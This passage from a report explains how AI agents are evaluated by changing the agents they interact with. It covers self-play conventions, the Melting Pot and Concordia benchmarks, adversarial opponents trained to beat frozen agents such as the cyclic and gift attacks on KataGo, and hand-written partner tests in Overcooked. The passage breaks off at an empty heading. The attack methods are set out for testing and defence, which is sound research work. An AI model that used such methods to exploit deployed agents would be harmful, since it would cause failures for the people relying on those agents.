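# Testing AI agents by changing the behavior of the agents they interact with

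## What it means to test an agent by changing the other agents

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to work toward a goal over many steps. Examples include self-driving cars, Go programs, chatbots that issue refunds and language models that negotiate prices. Most agents interact with others, such as drivers, opponents, customers or other programs, whose behavior partly determines how well the agent does. For example, a self-driving car that merges easily among polite drivers may get stuck on the ramp when nobody makes room.

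Developers usually measure an agent on a fixed set of tasks in which the other agents behave in one familiar way. They can also keep the agent and its task the same and change only how the other agents behave. This report calls such a test a *counterpart perturbation*. The *agent under test* is the system being evaluated, and a *counterpart* is any other agent, human or artificial, that it interacts with.

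The tester changes the counterpart's *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a policy as taking in the agent's whole history of observations and past actions, so an agent that studies its partner for ten seconds and then adapts is following one policy throughout. Holding the agent under test fixed therefore rules out retraining it but still lets it adapt during a test. This restriction is realistic because, as *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out, developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it.

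Changing the other agents can also save work. Leibo and colleagues observe that building a new test environment from scratch is about as much work as writing a new computer game, whereas any change to one agent's policy changes the world that the others face. Their suite, Melting Pot, has more than 80 test scenarios, most of which put unfamiliar agents into a game whose map, objects and physics the agent under test already knows.

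### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots approach each other in a corridor. They can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If one steps right and the other left, they end up on the same side and block each other. Passing scores 1 and getting stuck scores 0.

Suppose the developer trained the first robot by *self-play*, which means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. Early on, the copies try both sides. Stepping right happens to work slightly more often, though nothing about the corridor favors that side. Each copy then gains by stepping right because the other tends to, and soon both do it every time. The finished robot always steps right, and it scores 1 on every run with its training partner.

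An engineer now tests the robot's robustness by adding noise to its camera. The robot and its partner still both step right and pass each other. The score stays at 1 at any level of noise because the robot's choice never depended on the image. The engineer then brings in a partner that steps left, leaving the corridor, the camera and the robot's software unchanged, and the score drops to 0 on every run.

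Pedestrians also get into this situation when two of them dodge to the same side and then both dodge back. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (Siebinga and Abbink, 2025) calls this the "sidewalk salsa". Pedestrians usually avoid it by reading each other's position and heading, which the always-right robot does not do. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example for machines. Self-play teaches a robot to swerve left or right at random, so robots from separate training runs crash into each other half the time.

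Real robots pick up such habits. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, trained four-legged robots together in simulation and then ran the resulting policy on six physical robots. Groups that met head-on consistently yielded to the right, although the training objective had no term for coordinating turns. The habit helped because all six robots ran the same policy. A swarm that had learned to yield left would presumably have done as well on its own, but badly when it met this one.

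The philosopher David Lewis called such a habit a convention, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes as a regularity that sustains itself and settles a choice among alternatives. A game from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, shows how much relying on a convention can lower scores with strangers. Two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine on average, so their expected score is about 0.11. Players who pick the tenth lever score 0.9 with each other even if they have never met. Training scores therefore rank the two kinds of player in the wrong order if the goal is to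 play well with strangers.

Varying the environment during training does not fully prepare an agent for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that, in a cooperative foraging task, agents trained across many environments handled new goal locations well but scored lower with a new partner.

### One notation for several kinds of test

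The expected score of agent *a* with counterpart *c*, written U(a, c), is the average score over the randomness in the task and in both policies. In the corridor, U(right, right) = 1 and U(right, left) = 0. The letter *c* can also stand for a group of counterparts.

An ordinary benchmark gives U(a, c₀) for one counterpart c₀. Often c₀ is just the training partner or whatever script came with the simulator. A counterpart test gives one of two other quantities:

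- the average of U(a, c), with *c* drawn from some distribution D of counterparts;
- the minimum of U(a, c) over some set C of counterparts.

If one partner in a hundred steps left, the robot that always steps right has an average score of 0.99 and a minimum of 0. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) warns against relying on the average, because it hides rare failures that a product with enough users will eventually run into. But the minimum depends on which partners are in C, and if the left-stepping partner is left out, the robot's minimum is a perfect 1. It is hard to decide where D and C should come from, and the candidates range from recordings of people to counterparts trained to cause trouble.

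Melting Pot uses the average, as do language-model tests in the same tradition. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) separates the rules of a social situation from the population of characters in it, and scores an agent across many combinations of the two. Contestants who built agents for the team's 2024 competition did not know which situations or characters the final round would contain. The proportion of characters that are copies of the agent under test also varies. In "visitor" mode the agent is a newcomer among a majority of others, and in "resident" mode its own copies are the majority. The corridor robot gets stuck at every meeting when it is a lone visitor among left-steppers, but it rarely has a problem in a crowd of its own copies.

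*Input perturbation* instead alters what *a* sees or reads and keeps the counterpart at c₀. It measures U(a∘n, c₀), where a∘n is agent *a* receiving its observations through the alteration *n*. Camera noise is one example. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language-model agents. It edits exactly one of four things (the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool) and checks that the task is still solvable. All ten models tested scored lower, losing an average of 21.8 percent of their original score on a set of professional office tasks and 26.4 percent on a set of software-tool tasks. Input perturbations find real weaknesses, but they would not find the corridor robot's.

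Changing a counterpart differs from adding noise to the agent's observations, even though both affect the agent only through what it observes. Gleave and colleagues distinguish the two by what is physically possible. Another driver can change what a car's camera picks up by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Knott and colleagues offer a distinction that is more useful to a test designer, based on whether the right response depends on who the partner is. Noise makes the correct action harder to find, while a new partner can change which action is correct. For example, if stepping right is correct with the usual partner, it is still correct when the camera is blurred, but it is wrong with a partner who steps left.

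The distinction between changing what an agent observes and changing how other agents behave is less clear when they interact through language. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) classes typos and rephrasings in a user's query as changes to the agent's observations, which seems right, since the user wants the same thing and would react in the same way. But some edits in *AgentPerturb* remove a fact from the request that the agent can recover by asking the simulated user, which is close to testing the agent with a user who volunteers less information.

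### Why a recording is not a counterpart

A recording of human behavior is a realistic and cheap counterpart, but it can't adjust when the agent under test acts differently from the one the person was reacting to. For example, if a pedestrian was recorded stepping right because an oncoming robot had stepped right, the replayed pedestrian will walk straight into a robot that steps left.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for cars. They took 2,636 recorded traffic scenes, gave the main car a different but drivable path, and replayed everyone else exactly as recorded. In 83.46 percent of the scenes, at least one replayed vehicle collided with the car. They had picked scenes and paths that forced an interaction, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary roads, but it shows how misleading replay can be as a test of a car that departs from its recorded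 path.

In the strict sense, a *closed-loop test* is one in which the other agents respond to what the tested agent does. The driving literature often uses the term more loosely. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists "closed-loop" and "reactive" as separate properties in its survey of benchmarks, and some benchmarks have only the first. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the tested car's view updates as it moves, but the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever it does.

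### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

How harsh a counterpart can fairly be depends on its goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts situations by whether the parties' payoffs always move in opposite directions, always move together, or do some of each. When C contains every possible counterpart, the minimum of U(a, c) means something very different in each case.

In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so the counterpart that pushes U(a, c) as low as possible is an opponent trying to win, and no legal move by such an opponent is unfair. In two-player games of this kind, called zero-sum games, some policy guarantees at least a certain average score against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always throws rock has a minimum of −1, because paper beats it every time, while a player who throws at random averages 0 against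 any opponent. The low minimum therefore shows a fault that another policy does not have. In Go with draws ruled out, perfect play forces a win for one of the two colors, so a perfect player who takes each color half the time wins at least half of all games. A program that nearly always loses to some opponent therefore has a real weakness, however odd that opponent's moves look.

This is also why the arbitrary habits agents learn in self-play do less harm in two-player zero-sum games. Optimal policies in these games are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues note, at least against optimal opponents, but a trained program is not guaranteed to be optimal.

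The corridor is a case of shared interests because both robots are trying to get through. We can add a second agent under test that slows down, watches which way its partner goes and takes the free side. We can then add a partner that parks across the corridor.

| Agent under test | Partner steps right | Partner steps left | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
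| Watches, then takes the free side | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only the first two partners, the minimum score distinguishes the bad robot from the good one. Adding the third gives both a minimum of 0, as it would any possible robot. Knott and colleagues give a similar example from a cooking game, where a partner can hold every team to zero by standing at the counter where soup must be delivered. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) includes a payoff table in which one of the counterpart's actions loses the pair a point whatever the other player does. A counterpart trained to minimize the score always takes that action, even though it loses too (self-sabotage). The unrestricted worst case shows that the task needs a partner, which the designer already knew, so the tester has to limit C to learn anything about the agent.

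Driving and bargaining lie between these two. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to go first. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car surrounded by traffic that can do nothing to guarantee that the others will not hit it. They therefore require that a car never cause an accident, rather than never be in one, and that it be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to their model, says that nobody can assure safety without assumptions about the other vehicles. The word "reasonable" in effect limits C, and much of the argument about a driving test will be over what it covers. The limit can also be too tight, leaving out drivers who are assertive but are not trying to cause a crash. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative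 AI*, self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at intersections.

Suppose that, in a bargaining test, a seller will accept any price above $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100. If the buyer refuses every offer, all sellers earn zero, so the test can't distinguish between them. A buyer who opens at $61 and concedes slowly wants a low price, as ordinary buyers do, and will quickly show which sellers give in easily.

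Tests are cleanest when the agents' interests are opposed, but such cases are the exception. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that the vast majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices contain some common interest. Machine-learning research has nonetheless focused more on pure conflict than economics has, with about 10 to 15 percent of its citations to multi-agent work going to such games, compared with 2 percent in economics.

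Researchers have changed the other agents in several settings. They have trained opponents against one frozen agent in simulated robot contests and in Go, supplied difficult partners in a cooperative cooking game, and simulated other traffic for self-driving cars. They have also tested language-model negotiators against scripted bargainers, and customer-service agents with language models playing different customers. In teams and markets of language-model agents, they have included some members that are uncooperative or dishonest.

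## Opponents trained to beat one fixed agent: simulated robots and Go

A tester who wants a counterpart that defeats a particular agent can train one. Gleave and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 with simulated robots. They took agents that other researchers had already trained, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each one with the single goal of winning. An *adversary* is a counterpart that someone has trained or written to make the agent under test do badly. (Many papers call the agent under test the victim.)

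### How freezing one player simplifies the game

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the player never changes, an opponent can try each throw a few hundred times and find, without any theory of how the player thinks, that paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. An opponent facing a player who adapts has to keep guessing what comes next.

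The same simplification works in any two-player game. Let *s* be the state of the game, *x* the adversary's action and *y* the action of the agent under test. The rules give the probability T(s′ | s, x, y) of each possible next state s′. While both players are learning, the adversary is chasing a moving target, because the other player's choice of *y* keeps changing. Once the agent under test follows a fixed policy π, the tester can average its choices into the rules:

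T_π(s′ | s, x) = Σ_y π(y | s) · T(s′ | s, x, y)

The action *y* no longer appears on the left. The agent under test is now part of the environment, so the adversary has an ordinary one-player problem. (If the agent under test has a memory, the state must include its contents.) The adversary must choose actions that maximize the expected value of Σ_t γ^t r_t, where r_t is its reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Standard reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can work on this problem without knowing π, because the adversary only has to play against the frozen agent many times. The method therefore also works on an agent whose internals the tester can't inspect.

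In a zero-sum game, training the adversary pushes the agent's score U(a, c) toward its minimum over all counterparts, but rarely reaches it. An agent's score against a trained adversary therefore shows that its worst case is at least that bad. If training fails to produce a winning adversary, the tester learns much less, because a longer or luckier run might have succeeded. In a cooperative task, the tester also has to restrict the adversary to rational behavior to keep it from sabotaging itself.

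### A blocker that never stands up

In You Shall Not Pass, one of the games Gleave and colleagues used, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of the other robot's joints. The runner and its normal opponent had trained by self-play, against random older versions of each other, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of each round, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

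The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of rounds, while the adversary stopped it in 86 percent. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the runner fell, the researchers ran a control. They "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's observations with fixed values typical of the start of a round, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. Masking made the runner do worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. But the masked runner won 99 percent of rounds against the adversary, which shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

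Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have had this effect by substituting a blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Each won less than 1 percent of rounds, so the runner coped well with unfamiliar behavior in general, and it took training to find the positions that made the runner fall. In a penalty-kick game, however, random and motionless goalkeepers won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time. The trained adversary's success there is less remarkable, because the kickers already did badly against goalkeepers that made no attempt to defend.

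The method also had limits. In a sumo game, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring rather than lie down. One agent fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of rounds, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than the best normal opponents did. The method did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the agent observes, which here were 24 joint positions for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged robot. That is plausible, but two body types are weak evidence, and a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

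Retraining the runner against the adversary protected it from that adversary only. The adversary's win rate fell from more than 85 percent to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss, though the normal blocker still won 57 percent of rounds, about nine percentage points more than before. The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. This was some progress, because tripping is a form of blocking, whereas a competent runner should not fall just because it sees an opponent lying down.

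### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially good at their games, which might explain their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it also searches a tree of possible continuations. The size of this search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

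The adversary searches too, but it can't predict KataGo's replies in the usual way. A program in self-play assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it would, and the adversary and KataGo play nothing alike. Wang and colleagues solved this by using KataGo's own network inside the adversary's search:

1. When it is the adversary's turn in an imagined continuation, the search picks a move that the adversary's network and earlier visits rate as promising.
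2. When it is KataGo's turn, the search runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from its output.
3. When the search reaches a new position, the adversary's network evaluates it, and the result changes the ratings of the moves that led there.
4. After 600 visits, the adversary uses these results to choose its move in the real game.

This takes more access than the robot attack did, because the tester has to run KataGo's network on arbitrary positions, though the tester doesn't need to read its weights. The prediction is also imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's search. A more exact version simulates that search in full, but this multiplies the amount of computation by KataGo's search budget.

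The adversary began with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. Untrained, it would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary they trained exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a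 more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of the same color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player captures a group by filling the last of them.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of connected stones, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary also surrounds the ring from the outside, so the ring slowly runs out of liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses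 only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. These are the results against KataGo without the passing patch, with the adversary at 600 visits throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

A single move takes more than an hour at 10 million visits on high-end consumer hardware, so users can't realistically fix the problem by searching more.

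The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player overall. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of circular result as a sign of a specific weakness, since no ranking by general skill could produce it. They also describe concurrent work by another team, which trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. That opponent won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

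### Three defenses

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the newer networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

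Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest through two more rounds. By then, a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions. An adversary trained against the December 2023 network beat it in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The developer then added positions from this attack as well, and the same adversary won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Because they started from an existing adversary, the extra training took only 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 network.

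They also beat the December 2023 network with an attack that needs no ring. In the *gift attack*, KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise have been captured survives, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly when KataGo searched more.

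For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. When training KataGo, they had it play 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, which maintained its skill at ordinary Go. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But a ninth adversary, trained against the final network, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. KataGo's network did not generalize from one of these attacks to the next, although a person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all.

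The defense gave KataGo some protection. An adversary that had not taken part in the arms race won 81 percent of games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to stop known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114.

The arms race also shows that a failed attack can mislead testers. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those networks. A tester who had stopped after the earlier failures might have declared the networks safe.

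For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, the type KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on very large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained theirs from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary still beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

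The table gives the main results. It lists each adversary's training compute as a percentage of the compute used to train the network under test, including the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the researchers started from.

| Network under test | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
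| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds (ninth adversary) | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds (ninth adversary) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds (fresh adversary) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

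Wang and colleagues had estimated that the original attack used 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training. The 10 percent figure here uses a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The attack on the transformer took far more compute relative to its target's training, since the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and adapting the original adversary to it took 409.

A win rate above 50 percent isn't enough to show a blind spot. The 2022 KataGo network, which has no defenses, beats the nine-round network in 66 percent of games when both use 4,096 visits, because it plays slightly better Go. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails this standard if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand a few of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would consistently and knowingly get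 a much better result. All of the defended networks fail, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring.

These results cover networks from 2022 to May 2024. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network that is larger than any of them. Its strength in ordinary games is weak evidence that it would resist an adversary trained against it.

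### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues think self-play probably causes this weakness. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reading the board. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, neither learns to defend one. The program can then learn a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays against itself but fails badly on rings.

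Several findings fit this explanation. The cyclic attack works against many Go programs that trained by self-play, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The transformer had the weakness too, although it used a different kind of network and had learned only from its own games. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Both the transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to that adversary as they grew stronger during training.

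Networks that never trained by self-play can also have the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They had each network play the cyclic adversary 720 times from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70 percent of games and the one that combined convolutional and transformer layers in 24 percent. Self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless human games leave the same gap in the training data. They may well, because people who know how to save a ring rarely let a large one die.

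The difference between the two networks suggests that architecture does matter. But it is too early to call the hybrid a solution, because Ju and colleagues used an adversary trained against KataGo and did not retrain it against the hybrid. The defenses based on hand-made positions and the arms race also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary.

Self-play also doesn't easily explain why KataGo remained vulnerable after it began to train on rings. Each time, it learned to handle the rings it had seen but not the next variation. If a lack of examples had been the only problem, training on them should have fixed it. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may lie with deep learning more generally.

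In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum account of the same research, a reader suggests another explanation for some of the attacks. The adversary may delay KataGo's loss by enough moves that the network doesn't detect the danger, so the search explores the line leading to the loss too little. This explanation fits the gift attack, which stops working when KataGo searches more. It fits the cyclic attack less well, since the original version still won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits.

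### Training against many opponents in Street Fighter

Training against a varied population of opponents should help if the problem is that an agent plays only itself. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared six training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. The simplest method trained an agent against the game's built-in computer opponent. Two others trained a pair of agents at the same time. The remaining three trained agents against a growing collection of past agents, and one of these, league training, also included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agent.

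Ding then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it. These opponents won between 88 and 100 percent of matches. Agents from league training lost 94 percent, although their population had trained for more than ten times as many steps as the pairs of agents. The agent that had trained only against the built-in opponent lost 99 percent, so training against varied opponents helped a little.

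This is evidence against the idea that a population of opponents is enough to close the gap, but weaker evidence than the Go results. The built-in computer opponent beat most of the agents that Ding compared, and an opponent trained to beat an agent that limited may just be a better player. That can't explain KataGo's losses, because amateurs can beat the adversary that defeats it.

### Would anyone ever meet such an opponent?

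Every adversary described here came out of a long training run, but people have learned to play the Go attack themselves, so a Go program could face it outside a laboratory. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help on a public Go server. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that the team did not run. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on several leading Go programs.

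Some attacks are harder for people to copy than others. Tseng and colleagues describe Pelrine's attempts to copy them against the defended networks. The oblong ring attack worked on the third try, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A narrower ring attack took more than 20 tries at 512 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. In Street Fighter, Ding found that a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks beat the trained agents rather consistently, so people didn't need to copy an adversary.

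Searching directly for situations that an agent handles badly takes less computation than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which needs no training and works with any type of agent. But a situation found this way may never come up in a real game. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to a test that adds two chosen moves to a Go board, because the game record then includes a bad move that KataGo would not have made. A trained adversary starts from an empty board and makes only legal moves, so it reaches only positions that KataGo can be led into.

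The win rates still don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary use, because they come from games against the most damaging opponents the researchers could find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either the passing or the cyclic weakness before they published their findings. An estimate based on KataGo's games with people in those years would have put the risk of losing through the cyclic weakness near zero. After the adversary's games became public, an expert could beat the unchanged program nine times out of ten.

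## Difficult partners in a cooperative kitchen game

Researchers have tried two ways of creating difficult partners that don't simply sabotage a shared task, both in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. One team wrote the partners by hand. Another trained adversaries but allowed them only behavior that would be sensible with some partner.

### Self-play agents and human cooks

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version of the game. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or use whatever is in front of it. The researchers scored rounds of 400 steps.

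They expected self-play to cause more trouble in cooperative games than in competitive ones, and showed why with two small examples. In the competitive example, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, an agent that counts on a perfect partner aims for 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake.

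To test this, they recorded people cooking together in five kitchens and trained two models to imitate them, each on half the recordings. They used one model to train agents and the other as a stand-in for a human partner in the tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a worse cook than a self-play agent. But agents that trained directly with the stand-in scored much higher with it, so the self-play agents were also responding badly to their partner.

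Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. Agents trained with the imitation model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated stand-in couldn't do. If so, testing with a partner that never adapts can make an agent's failure look worse than it would be with people.

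Some of these habits resemble the corridor robot's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected both cooks to go around in one particular direction. People had no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one. It would wait there for a soup while the person filled the other pot.

### Writing the difficult partners by hand

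Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with people, but human behavior varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything. So they used unit testing, a software engineering practice in which a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output a correct program should give. Each of their tests sets up a situation in the kitchen with a particular partner and checks whether the agent does the sensible thing within a time limit.

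The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is sitting on a counter, for example, or the agent is holding an object it can't use. The right response is about the same whoever the partner is.
- **Unusual partners.** If the partner is blocking a dispenser, the agent should pick up the object it needs from a counter. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move. If both are holding the same object and the partner is closer to using it, the agent should put its own down.
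- **Partners that the agent can identify only from memory.** The partner stops moving, like a person who has left the keyboard, or moves at random. The agent should notice this over several steps and take over the partner's work.

Only the last two groups are counterpart perturbations. In the unusual-state tests, the tester changes the kitchen.

Knott and colleagues began by listing situations that a good cook should handle. They turned each one into concrete cases in which a person would find the right action obvious, and dropped the few that stayed ambiguous. They then looked for more situations by watching trained agents play and by playing with them in odd ways. Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because details that shouldn't matter can change what a learned agent does. They scored an agent on each test by its success rate over 50 runs. They developed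 the method in the original kitchens, then designed four new ones for the experiments so that the results would not depend on kitchens they already knew well.

To check that the tests were passable, they ran them on a planner, a hand-built program that lists the jobs to be done, picks one and works out a path. The planner has adjustable settings, such as how far it looks ahead and how often it pauses. They tried it at its most capable settings and at settings fitted to recordings of people, and also tested the models trained to imitate people:

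| Agent | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Partners identifiable from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, settings fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Imitation model | 21% | 45% | 29% |

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. The planner's results show that a program can pass most of the tests, but its designers also wrote the tests, and both may reflect the same idea of sensible cooking. The planner's 75 percent on the memory tests is odd, because it has no memory beyond a rule that makes it move at random when it gets stuck. An agent must therefore be able to pass many of those tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

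### Test scores and average reward

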